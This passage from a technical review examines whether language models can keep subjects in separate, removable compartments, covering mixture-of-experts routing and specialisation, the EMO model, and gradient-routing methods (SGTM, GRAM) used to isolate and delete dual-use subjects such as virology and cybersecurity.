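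Multiplying 1.4 by 2.74 gives about 3.8 times the original training compute. Four separate models, each covering a quarter of the languages, would take 4 times the original. Sharing therefore saves only about 4% of the compute, because the extra parameters almost cancel out the savings on text. A small error in the fitted exponents could turn this saving into a loss.

I think this is the best evidence in this section that separation can leave performance almost unchanged, though that depends on having enough text. Developers can buy more compute but can't easily get more Swahili text, so needing 32% less text is valuable for a language that has little of it. The formula also measures average loss, which would barely reflect whether a model knows a fact that appears in only one language in the training data. The loss penalty from adding languages was smaller in larger models, so reducing interference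 is a weaker reason to divide a very large model than a small one.

### Many specialised systems instead of one

Separation can also happen between whole AI systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned the habit of picturing highly advanced AI as a single mind pursuing goals, and started instead from how people produce AI systems and what those systems do. His alternative, comprehensive AI services, is a collection of systems that each perform some task, such as developing new AI systems. No single system has to be general for the collection to be general, because the collection can supply or create a service for whatever people need.

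Some services work this way. A language model can pass a chess position to Stockfish, a program that plays better than any human, so it doesn't need to play well itself. The handover is easy because the two programs only have to exchange a position and a move, which makes chess like Simon's room with thick walls. A doctor's question about an unusual infection is harder to pass on, since the answer may depend on the patient's history, other drugs and local outbreaks.

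*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a reply by someone who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, calls the ideas important but expresses scepticism about many of the conclusions. One common objection is that a unified system may work better than a collection of narrow ones. Since 2019, developers have mostly trained large general models and adapted them to many uses, which also counts against any version of Drexler's account in which they train a new model from scratch for each task.

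Specialised services also don't require compartments. If a company builds a translation service and a coding assistant on the same general model, both contain all of that model's knowledge of virology. Drexler's picture supports the idea that a capable system can have many parts, but those parts may all hold the same knowledge.

### Where the two sides disagree

The main factual disagreement is about how much domains share. Critics are thinking of pairs like Java and C#, while defenders are thinking of subjects that need only each other's summary results. The transfer score from *ATLAS* would measure this just as well for virology and immunology as for Spanish and Catalan, if both models started from the same general core. Without that core, most of the measured transfer would be knowledge of ordinary English.

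The two sides also disagree about who should draw the boundaries. Sutton favours leaving this to training, but in experiments by Mittal and colleagues, training often failed to find the right division between modules. Nowlan and Hinton found that the division depended strongly on what information the gating network received, so even a learned boundary reflects a designer's choices. A developer who wants to restrict virology must put the boundary around virology, even if another division would make the model more accurate, so what matters is how much that particular boundary reduces performance.

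Another disagreement is over whether a system can combine what its modules have learned separately. Predicting how a computer failure in a hospital would affect the spread of a virus takes knowledge of both computers and viruses. Opening both modules makes the knowledge available, but modules that were never trained together may not combine it well. Boopathy and colleagues found that their modular network could classify combinations of images absent from its training data. But in that task, the right answer for one image never depended on the others. Training on mixed examples would help, but 20 compartments make 190 pairs, and for many pairs there is probably little text that covers both subjects.

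Much of the remaining case depends on whether the modules may share a core. Longpre and colleagues compared training a 2-billion-parameter model on one language from scratch with starting from a model that already knew many. Starting from the multilingual model gave better results until training reached 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, after which the model trained from scratch was better. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the multilingual model. Most specialist subjects probably have far less text than that, so their modules should benefit from a core. Defenders of compartments usually assume a shared core, which weakens the argument about relearning S. But a developer can make almost any modular design appear to lose little performance by enlarging the core and training it on every text, so a small loss means little unless deleting a module also removes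 the knowledge it was supposed to hold.

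## What mixture-of-experts models show

Some of the largest language models consist mainly of experts. For the same training compute, these mixture-of-experts models outperform dense models, which use all their weights on every input. This suggests that dividing a network does not harm its performance. But developers divide these models to save computation, not to separate subjects, so the results support the case for compartments only if knowledge of a subject ends up in particular experts.

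### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the experts take the place of a single feed-forward network. The layer processes each token in four steps.

1. The router multiplies the list of numbers that represents the token, x, by a table of weights. This gives one score, sᵢ, for each expert.
2. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1: pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(sⱼ).
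3. The layer runs the k experts with the highest probabilities and skips the rest.
4. The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by its probability and adds up the results. Many models also have a shared expert, which runs on every token and adds its output to the sum.

In symbols, with Eᵢ(x) as the output of expert i:

output(x) = Σ pᵢ × Eᵢ(x) + E_shared(x), summing over the k chosen experts

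Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and the router gives the token "virus" scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. These scores convert to probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Experts 1 and 2 have the highest probabilities, so only they run, along with the shared expert. Real experts output thousands of numbers, but suppose that Expert 1 outputs 3, Expert 2 outputs −1 and the shared expert outputs 0.5. The layer's output is 0.64 × 3 − 0.24 × 1 + 0.5, or about 2.2. (Some models rescale the two chosen probabilities to add up to 1, which would make the output about 2.4.) If the model predicts the next token badly, training adjusts Experts 1 and 2 and the shared expert, but not Experts 3 and 4.

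Without some correction, a router can fall into sending nearly everything to a few experts, which then improve while the others learn little. The usual remedy is a load-balancing penalty, which Wang and colleagues write as

L = n × Σ fᵢ × Pᵢ

where n is the number of routed experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. If the four experts in the example share the work equally, and fᵢ counts each expert's share of all assignments, the penalty is 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If every token has the same scores as "virus", it rises to 4 × (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.24), about 1.8. The training program adds a small multiple of this penalty to the loss.

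### Size and efficiency

DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two leading developers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download), both use this design. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3%, on each token. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active. Each of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 61 layers has one shared expert and 384 routed experts, six of which run on each token. The shared expert is meant to hold what every token needs, so that the routed experts don't each have to store it. Models can work without one, and *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 128 routed experts and no shared expert.

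Much of the computation in these models still uses parameters shared by all tokens. Based on the dimensions in DeepSeek's report, each routed expert in DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 66 million parameters. Together, the routed experts make up roughly 97% of the model's parameters, but only about 24 billion of the 49 billion active on each token. The other 25 billion, which include the attention layers and the shared experts, run on every token and could hold knowledge of any subject.

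Mixture-of-experts models need much less compute than dense models to reach the same loss. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this advantage by training over 300 models, and found that it grew as the fraction of active experts fell and as the training budget rose. To check their formula for the advantage, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute.

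With equal compute, mixture-of-experts models score higher on tests than dense models. Wang and colleagues trained a dense model and a standard mixture-of-experts model on the same 130 billion tokens, with about a billion active parameters each. The mixture-of-experts model scored 37.5 on MMLU, compared with 33.0 for the dense model, and averaged 51.0, compared with 41.5, on five question-answering tests that required answers in words.

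In these comparisons, the mixture-of-experts model had many more parameters in total. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, also kept the total number of parameters equal, and found that a mixture-of-experts model could still outperform a dense one if the fraction of active parameters was in a suitable range. Such a model uses less computation per token, so it needs more training text to use the same computing budget, and the study reports that reusing text can meet this need. However, *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data, meaning that they learn its peculiarities at the expense of predicting new text. This may be a problem for a module on a narrow subject, which might well have to reuse its text many times.

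In all of these models, the router can send any token to any expert. If an expert that learned mostly from cookery texts is good at predicting lists of quantities, the router can use it for a chemistry paper. Compartments prevent this sharing, so the efficiency of ordinary mixture-of-experts models doesn't show how much performance a compartmentalised model would lose.

### What ordinary experts specialise in

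Wang and colleagues found that ordinary experts specialise in things like prepositions. They took the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents, grouped the tokens by which experts the router favoured, and had an AI system label the groups. In the standard model, the tokens of a single document were scattered across many groups. In the first three layers of DeepSeek's V4 models, a fixed formula picks experts from the token's identity regardless of context, so "cell" goes to the same experts in a biology paper as in a prison memoir.

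What experts specialize in seems to depend on how often the router chooses between them. According to the survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), routing each token separately tends to produce specialists in word classes such as nouns and verbs, while routing a whole passage at once tends to group experts by topic.

Some researchers do find experts that specialise in subjects. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts as performing narrow tasks, often within one domain. In the model ERNIE, one expert in a middle layer responded to words such as "and", "or" and "that". Experts that came close to specialising in a whole domain appeared mostly in the middle-to-late layers.

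Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer an explanation for these conflicting findings by looking at neurons, the individual units within each expert. They scored how much each neuron matters for a type of text as

importance = √(Σ (p × a)²) × ‖w‖

Here p is the weight the router gives to the neuron's expert on a token, a is how strongly the neuron responds, and ‖w‖ is how much the neuron adds to the expert's output for a given strength of response. The sum runs over all tokens in the sample. They used nine types of text, including medical questions, mathematics, code and Chinese, and picked the most important 6.25% of neurons in each layer of six models.

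Two samples of the same type of text shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, while samples of different types shared 15% to 24%. Chance alone would give about 6%. The models' neurons were therefore partly specialised by subject, but the divisions didn't follow the boundaries between experts. Only 28% to 40% of the top neurons for one type of text were exclusive to it, though that range would probably be higher if some of the nine types hadn't been the same subject in another format. The experts with unusually many of a subject's exclusive neurons made up 13% to 23% of all experts and held 66% to 83% of those neurons. Deleting these experts would leave between a sixth and a third of the subject's exclusive neurons, and would also remove neurons that matter for other subjects.

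These locations can also move during training. Zhou and colleagues found that the ranking of neurons kept changing during the main phase of training, even when the ranking of experts looked fairly stable. A developer who located the virology knowledge halfway through training would have to locate it again at the end.

Ordinary experts are so mixed in what they handle that a few of them can't cover a whole subject. The standard model lost about 10 points with a quarter of its experts, and about 15 when Wang and colleagues kept only an eighth. A 15-point drop on MMLU would take the model from 42.4 to about 27, close to the 25 expected from guessing.

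### How EMO groups its experts by subject

EMO has the same architecture as the standard model but a different rule for choosing experts. During training, its router averages each expert's probability over all the tokens in a document. The d experts with the highest averages form the pool that all the document's tokens must share.

In the four-expert example, suppose d is 3 and the pool for a document contains Experts 1, 3 and 4. The layer would normally use Experts 1 and 2 for the token "virus", but Expert 2 is outside the pool, so it uses Experts 1 and 3. The token loses the router's second choice, but the experts in the pool get more training together on documents of this kind. With FlexOlmo and Branch-Train-MiX, by contrast, developers assign experts to subjects in advance.

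Load balancing turned out to be important in training. It normally works on a few documents at a time, which pushes tokens from the same document towards different experts and so works against the pool. Wang and colleagues instead calculated the load-balancing penalty over many documents, so different documents could use different experts while the total workload stayed even.

The size of the pool, d, also mattered. With d fixed at 32, the model scored 36.6 on MMLU using its best 32 experts but only 33.6 using all of them. When the researchers chose d at random for each document, between 8 and 128, the score with all experts rose to 38.1. A routing restriction that is too rigid can therefore reduce performance considerably.

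The final EMO model has 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active, with one shared and 127 routed experts in each layer. Wang and colleagues trained it on a trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a last phase, and trained a standard model the same way for comparison. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, EMO scored 42.8 with all 128 experts, 41.4 with 32, 39.9 with 16 and 36.1 with 8.

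A single prompt containing a few solved problems was enough to choose a good set of experts. Even with a more elaborate selection method, the standard model's scores fell sharply as experts were removed. The researchers also took a fully trained standard model and used EMO's rule only for the final 50 billion tokens of training. It then scored 42.3 on MMLU with all experts and 38.8 with 32. A developer could therefore get some of the benefit by retrofitting an existing model instead of training a new one.

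EMO's groups also correspond better to recognisable subjects, such as health, news reporting, and US politics and elections. For 24 categories of web page, Wang and colleagues measured how similar each pair was in its use of experts, with a score of 1 meaning that both categories used the experts in identical proportions. Most pairs scored above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO. The separation was clearest in the later layers, while the early layers of both models showed little organisation by subject.

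The averages exclude the exams' miscellaneous category, "other". In shorter training runs, EMO's subsets did worse on those questions than models of the same size trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that EMO's abilities are localised, since no small group of experts covers miscellaneous questions. The result also means the 1-point loss applies only when a user's questions stay within a known subject.

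In a preliminary test of updating one part of the model, the researchers took out 32 experts, trained them further, and put them back. The complete model improved, but did not perform as well as the 32 experts used alone. The researchers also suggest disabling groups of experts to restrict risky biomedical knowledge, but present this as future work.

### Does EMO match a standard model?

Wang and colleagues say that the complete EMO model matches the standard one. Their results for complete models are below. MC9 is the average of nine multiple-choice tests, Gen5 is the average of five tests that require written answers, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

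| Test | Standard, 1T tokens | EMO, 1T tokens | Dense, 130B tokens | Standard, 130B tokens | EMO, 130B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC9 | 63.9 | 63.1 | 54.1 | 60.1 | 59.1 |
| Gen5 | 59.7 | 57.9 | 41.5 | 51.0 | 49.2 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 | 33.0 | 37.5 | 38.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 | 12.2 | 15.8 | 15.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

EMO is ahead on MMLU and behind on the other four measures, after both the long and the short training runs. The gap on GSM8K and the small differences on MMLU could be partly due to chance. The gap on Gen5, which is 1.8 points at both training lengths, is harder to attribute to chance. Gen5's five tests contain nearly 40,000 questions, so the particular choice of questions should change the difference between two models by only about 0.4 points. Another pair of runs from different random starting weights might still give a somewhat different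 result.

A rough calculation converts these gaps into amounts of training data. Going from 130 billion to a trillion tokens raised the standard model's Gen5 score by 8.7 points. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the token count, the standard model would have passed EMO's final score of 57.9 at about 660 billion tokens. The same calculation gives 630 to 650 billion for MC9, MMLU-Pro and GSM8K. EMO's compute ratio would therefore be about 0.65 on those four measures and above 1 on MMLU. The 0.65 could easily be far off, because each curve is based on only two measurements and these are test scores rather than losses.

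Even so, "matches" is a slight overstatement. Most users would barely notice the difference between EMO and the standard model, but it seems to be more than noise, and closing it with extra training could take a lot of compute. EMO keeps most of the standard model's advantage over a dense one. On Gen5 in the short runs, the standard model was 9.5 points ahead of the dense model and EMO was 7.7 points ahead.

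### Recall and reasoning

Extra experts seem to improve a model's recall of facts more than its reasoning. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) gave an early theoretical argument for this, using a simplified one-layer transformer.

To study memory, they considered a model that has to learn arbitrary labels for N random examples. A dense model needs roughly N parameters, all of them active. A mixture-of-experts model can divide the examples among K experts, so it needs only about N/K + K × m active parameters, where m is the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents a token). With a million examples, 100 experts and a width of 100, this is about 20,000 active parameters instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Both models store about the same total number of parameters.

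The proof about reasoning uses the problem of deciding whether a route of exactly two steps connects two particular points in a network. To solve it, the layer has to combine information about both points' connections, all of which has to fit within the model's width. A mixture-of-experts model with K experts is narrower by a factor of √K than a dense model with the same total number of parameters. With enough experts it becomes too narrow to solve the problem, and adding more experts of the same width doesn't help. The proof doesn't apply directly to real models, because they have dozens of layers and can write out intermediate steps.

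Their experiments agreed with the theory. When trained to memorise a phone book, mixture-of-experts models did as well as dense models with the same total number of parameters, using much less computation. When the task was to find the shortest path through a network, adding experts didn't improve accuracy, but making a dense model wider did. Among models trained on 65 billion tokens of real text, mixture-of-experts models roughly matched dense ones with equal total parameters on world knowledge but did worse on mathematics and common sense.

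Comparing models with equal total parameters is hard on mixture-of-experts models, because the dense model uses far more computation on every token. When active parameters are equal, experts seem to help with reasoning. In Wang and colleagues' short runs, for example, the standard mixture-of-experts model scored 5.2 on GSM8K and the dense model scored 2.7.

In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding experts can eventually reduce performance. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2 to 16 ran on each token, all on the same 125 billion tokens. Adding experts kept lowering training loss and raising scores on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. On GSM8K, a mathematics test, scores improved up to a point and then declined, even though training loss was still falling. Among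 models with many active parameters, those with fewer inactive experts did better at mathematics. In further experiments, they found the same pattern in programming.

The decline persisted when the researchers had each model answer every GSM8K problem 128 times and took the most common answer. It also persisted when they separately trained the models on similar problems with reinforcement learning. Both methods raised the scores, but models with too many experts still scored lower than those with fewer.

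Nakamura and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reasoning benefits from more computation per token, which inactive experts don't provide, and dividing a fixed amount of text among more experts leaves each with less to learn from. In their models, reasoning was best at around 20 training tokens per parameter, counting inactive parameters, while recall kept improving as the number of parameters grew. Counted the same way, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had about 21 tokens per parameter (33 trillion tokens for 1.6 trillion parameters), MiMo-V2-Flash about 87 and EMO about 71. By this standard, these models don't appear to have had too little data for their size, but the best ratio may be different for them. Nakamura and colleagues expect that with more training data, models that use a smaller fraction of their parameters for each token could be best even for reasoning.

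The boundary between recall and reasoning is also less clear than these studies suggest. *Mixture of Parrots* classifies HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, as reasoning, while Nakamura and colleagues classify it as memorisation.

Results from 2026 fit the general pattern, but the comparisons are less controlled. DeepSeek reports that, before fine-tuning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 55.2 on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, while the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters, 13 billion active) scored 30.1. On GSM8K, a mathematics test, they scored 92.6 and 90.8, but neither had much room to improve. The gap was 7 points on a harder mathematics test. The larger model also has nearly four times as many active parameters. *MobileMoE* (2026) similarly found that small mixture-of-experts models had their largest advantage over dense ones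 in factual knowledge and reading comprehension, but the dense models came from several developers with different training data.

This pattern is encouraging for compartments that hold mainly facts. A virology module would add parameters that most tokens don't use, and such parameters seem to improve recall with little extra computation. Engram takes this idea further by storing information in a lookup table. Reasoning about those facts would depend more on the computation per token, much of which happens in parts of the model that are always active. But these studies varied the number of experts without confining any subject to particular experts, so they don't show how well a shared core can reason with facts it has never learned itself.

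## Modules trained to hold one domain within a single model

Ordinary mixture-of-experts models spread each subject over many experts, because nothing in their training keeps a subject together. To keep subjects separate, developers can label the training text by subject, reserve some weights for each subject they may want to remove, and control which weights learn from which text. Three papers published between December 2025 and July 2026 tested methods of this kind, called SGTM, GRAM and NULLs. They give the most direct evidence on how compartments affect performance, because the researchers deleted or disabled each compartment and checked what the model still knew.

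### Gradient routing

SGTM and GRAM both derive from gradient routing, and NULLs works on a similar principle. At each step, ordinary training calculates a gradient for every weight, which measures how a small change in that weight would alter the error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. Cloud and colleagues added a mask, a set of multipliers for the gradients that depends on the text. In its simplest form, the change to a weight is

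Δw = −η × m × g

where g is the gradient, η is a small number that sets the size of each step, and m is the mask. A mask of 1 lets the weight learn from the text, and a mask of 0 prevents it. Suppose η is 0.1, and a virology paper produces a gradient of 0.4 for a weight in the shared core and 0.2 for a weight in the virology module. If the mask is 0 for the core and 1 for the module, the core weight stays where it is and the module weight falls by 0.02.

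The core still helps predict the virology text, so the module has to store only what the core lacks, but the core learns nothing from that text.

Masks can depend on single tokens, whole documents or any other label, and they work with standard training algorithms. A later paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), calls the whole procedure "expand-route-ablate", which means adding some weights, routing the chosen text to them, and then deleting them.

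### Isolating biology in a model trained on Wikipedia

SGTM (selective gradient masking) is the method behind the biology experiment by Shilov and colleagues. In each layer of a 254-million-parameter model, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units and one of the 32 attention heads for biology. They then treated three classes of text differently:

| Training text | Weights that run | Weights that learn |
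|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Biology weights only |
| Labelled as not biology | General weights only | General weights only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The second row trains the model to work without its biology weights, which the researchers set to zero afterwards. The third row allows for uncertain labels. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. The researchers labelled only a tenth of the remaining text as "not biology" and left the rest unlabelled, since an article about medicine or farming may contain some biology.

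The original form of gradient routing places its masks at points inside the network instead of on individual weights. Gradients travel backwards through the layers, so blocking them at one point also changes the gradients of everything before it. Restricted text can also update some weights outside the compartment. In the Wikipedia test, the original form finished training only about as good as a filtered model 20% of the way through its training. SGTM masks the weights' own gradients and largely avoids this problem.

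Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two kinds of data filtering. The weak filter removed only biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and the environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps. The table gives each method's compute penalty, which is the percentage by which the baseline's compute could be cut with the baseline still matching the method. A negative penalty means the method beat the baseline.

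| Method | General subjects | Subjects close to biology | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | about 95% |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | about 95% |
| SGTM, biology weights deleted | 5% or 6% | 38% | 99% |

A 6% penalty is similar to a compute ratio of 0.94, but the two are calculated differently. Shilov and colleagues converted losses into compute using a curve fitted to four models of different sizes, while the compute ratio uses the learning curve of a single baseline.

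The 38% penalty on neighbouring subjects matters more than the 6%. The weak filter's 7% shows roughly how much performance on those subjects drops when only the biology articles are missing, so most of the 38% comes from the method. A likely cause is that 90% of the articles on medicine and chemistry were unlabelled. The biology weights ran and learned on those articles, so they probably stored some medical and chemical knowledge, which the researchers then deleted. A nurse might notice this loss more than a history student would. The strict filter did even worse on these subjects because it removed all their articles.

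SGTM also learned biology poorly. The model had an 85% penalty on biology before the researchers deleted anything, so it was of little use for the subject even to someone with permission to open the compartment. The labelled biology text could update only the few weights reserved for it.

A looser arrangement did much better. Shilov and colleagues reserved 256 feed-forward units instead of 64, and let biology text also update the second half of each feed-forward layer and the lists of numbers that represent tokens. The open model's penalty on biology fell to 30%. The model had a 3% penalty on neighbouring subjects and did 1% better than the baseline on general subjects. After deletion, the penalty on biology was 88%, so the model kept somewhat more biology than with the strict arrangement. Shilov and colleagues describe these results as early findings.

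### GRAM's layers and settings

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), the method of Roland and colleagues, handles several compartments in one model. Each feed-forward layer has a large core and one small module for each restricted subject. Its output is

h_out = Σ mᵢ × Eᵢ(h_in)

where h_in is the list of numbers entering the layer, E₁ is the core, and E₂, E₃ and so on are the modules. Each mᵢ is a switch, either 1 or 0, and the core's switch is always 1. Suppose that for one number in the output the core contributes 2.0, the virology module 0.3 and the cybersecurity module −0.1. The layer outputs 2.3 for a user with access to virology, and 2.0 for a user with no special access. There is no router. The label on the text sets the switches during training, and the operator sets them afterwards.

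Three settings control how the model learns:

- Auxiliary spread is the probability that the core also learns from a batch of restricted text.
- Core robustness is the probability that a batch of general text also runs through, and trains, one randomly chosen module.
- The auxiliary factor sets how often restricted text appears in training, compared with its natural share.

Auxiliary spread trades isolation against competence. Roland and colleagues varied it from 0 to 1 in small models trained on children's stories, and measured compute ratios:

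| Text | Spread 0 | Spread 1 |
|---|---|---|
| General topics | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Topic of an open module | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Topic of a deleted module | 0.69 | 0.89 |

Full isolation therefore lowered performance on both general topics and the module's own topic. Letting the core learn from all topics restored performance on both, but left the model nearly as good at the deleted topics as at the others. This supports the critics' argument that separating bodies of text prevents useful transfer, although the texts separated here were very similar stories.

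Core robustness matters because a core that has never run with a module performs worse when one is switched on. Core robustness values between 0.4 and 0.8 gave a ratio of about 0.93 on general topics, whether or not a module was switched on. At a value of 1, the core came to depend on the modules, and its ratio fell to 0.79 when the researchers deleted them all.

The main story experiment trained a model with 26 million parameters on two million stories covering 48 topics, using a spread of 0.3 and a core robustness of 0.5. Four of the topics, including alien encounters and bygone eras, had modules. Roland and colleagues made the core slightly smaller than the baseline's feed-forward layers to leave room for a module without using more weights on each token. They compared GRAM with five separate models trained on filtered data, one without any of the four topics and four that each included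 one of them. On general topics, GRAM's ratio was 0.94 and filtering's was 0.96. The ratios were 0.95 and 0.96 on topics the model was meant to keep, and 0.77 and 0.78 on topics it was meant to lose. These differences are all within the margins of error, so most of the drop below 1 also occurs with filtering. The shared core seems essential, because DEMix, which lacks one, scored only 0.25 on general topics.

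Roland and colleagues also increased the number of modules from 4 to 20. They always set apart 20% of the training text for the restricted topics, so each module had less to learn from as the number grew. The ratio stayed at about 0.88 on general topics and about 0.9 on kept topics. Adding modules therefore barely reduced performance, but setting apart more text appears to have reduced it more. With four modules, the ratio on general topics was 0.94 when the modules held about 8% of the text (assuming topics of equal size) and about 0.88 when they held 20%.

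### Four dual-use subjects in a larger model

Results from children's stories may not carry over to subjects like virology, so Roland and colleagues also trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, program code and scientific papers. Four subjects had modules: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The core's text included scientific papers on other subjects in the same format, so that a module's measured benefit would not come from learning how papers are laid out.

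Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the strictest form of GRAM, in which the general weights learn nothing from restricted text. In the 800-million-parameter models, however, the spread was 0.5, so the general weights learned from about half of the restricted batches.

The ratio on general text was about 1 whether the virology module was off, on, or set to any strength in between. With the module on, the ratio on virology was about 0.98. After deletion, the models were about as weak on the restricted subjects as models trained on filtered data, and the missing knowledge was about as hard to restore by further training. Restoring it was broadly as hard with SGTM and NULLs.

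The 0.98 comes from a comparison in which GRAM was trained on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics at three times their natural frequency, and Lisp at four times, while the baseline was trained on each at its natural frequency. Roland and colleagues repeated this text because the way they grouped text into batches slowed the modules' learning. When they corrected the grouping in a 200-million-parameter model and stopped repeating the restricted text, the ratio was 0.99 on general text and 1.11 on the subjects of open modules. This suggests that an open module can do better than the undivided baseline on its own subject, perhaps because it adds weights that no other subject uses, but the result comes from a single run.

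A simpler method did almost as well. Roland and colleagues trained a model on the core text alone, froze it, and then trained a small adapter for each subject using LoRA, a common technique that adds a few new weights to each layer. With the virology adapter on, the model's ratio on virology was about 0.95, and it performed similarly to GRAM on general text and deleted subjects. A core trained without a restricted subject can therefore support a good module for it, at least when the subject has only 40 million tokens of text. Roland and colleagues warn that adapters may not perform as well when there is much more to learn. In the story experiment, where adapter training took more of the budget, the adapter method scored 0.84 on general topics.

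### Opening several modules at once

GRAM's modules did not interfere with each other when an operator switched on several, even though GRAM trained with at most one module active at a time. With all four modules on, the ratio on virology was the same as with only the virology module on. The adapters interfered with each other, and switching on all four reduced performance on every type of text. Roland and colleagues don't know why GRAM's modules combine better. Four modules can be on or off in 16 combinations, so one GRAM model could replace 16 filtered ones.

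This result only partly answers the earlier question about combining separately learned knowledge. Each test text covered one subject, so the tests show that an open cybersecurity module does not interfere with virology, but not whether the model can use both modules to answer one question, such as how a computer failure in a hospital would affect the spread of a virus. In GRAM, each module's output goes into the next layer, where the core and the other modules can use it. But the core and modules were trained to use two modules' outputs together only on the unlabelled batches in one experiment.

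### When labels are missing

With perfect labels, data filtering is the standard against which other methods are measured, but any restricted text that the labels miss trains the shared weights. Gradient routing handles missed text better because of an effect Cloud and colleagues named absorption. Once labelled text has made a module good at a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also mostly changes the module, even if no mask prevents the core from learning.

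Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, reserving some of the weights for Spanish. After training, they ran unlabelled stories through the model and compared the size of the gradients. Stories in each language mainly changed the weights for that language.

They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the model:

leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens

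The researchers measured leakage by estimating how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to match the model's loss on Spanish after its Spanish weights were deleted, then dividing by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens in the training data. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.7%. Data filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from every document the filter misses. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, leaked more.

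The trend is encouraging, but these models are tiny, and Spanish is much easier to tell from English than virology is from immunology. The benefit also came with worse performance on English. When 1% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, SGTM finished training with about the same English loss as the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training.

Roland and colleagues found the same advantage with the four dual-use subjects. They removed half of the labels at random and trained 400-million-parameter models. Filtering and the adapter method treated unlabelled text as general text, while GRAM ran and trained the core and every module on it. With all the modules deleted, the ratio on restricted subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for the other two methods. On general text, it was 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for the others.

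The best method therefore depends on how many labels are missing. If the labels are complete, filtering and adapters remove knowledge about as well as GRAM and are simpler. If many are missing, GRAM removes far more knowledge than they do, but slightly reduces general performance.

In the half-labelled experiment, Roland and colleagues had to shrink each module from 10% of the baseline's feed-forward layers to 1.25%, and they reported results only with every module deleted, so nobody knows whether modules this small would work well when open. The missing labels were also chosen at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document, such as a virology discussion in the middle of a forum about pets. Roland and colleagues list such errors among their open questions. Filtering with perfect labels scored only 0.92 on general text in this experiment, although it removed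 just 1% of the data and scored 0.99 in the 800-million-parameter models. Differences of a few hundredths between experiments may therefore mean very little.

### Results from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

If Sutton's bitter lesson applies to compartments, they should reduce performance more as models get larger. Roland and colleagues trained GRAM, the adapter method and a filtered model at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They increased the amount of text in proportion to model size, from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens, and kept restricted text at 1% of the general text. GRAM stayed close to both the baseline and the filtered model on general text at every size, so the predicted growth in performance loss did not appear in this range.

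Deleting a module, by contrast, had a greater effect on larger models, which fell further behind the baseline on deleted subjects whether they used GRAM, adapters or filtering. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on virology mostly by learning ordinary English, which it can get from any text, whereas a larger model already knows English, so more of its improvement depends on learning virology itself. These losses are relative to the baseline, however, and they point out that larger models are still better than smaller ones at the deleted subjects in absolute terms. A developer worried about dangerous knowledge would care about the absolute level.

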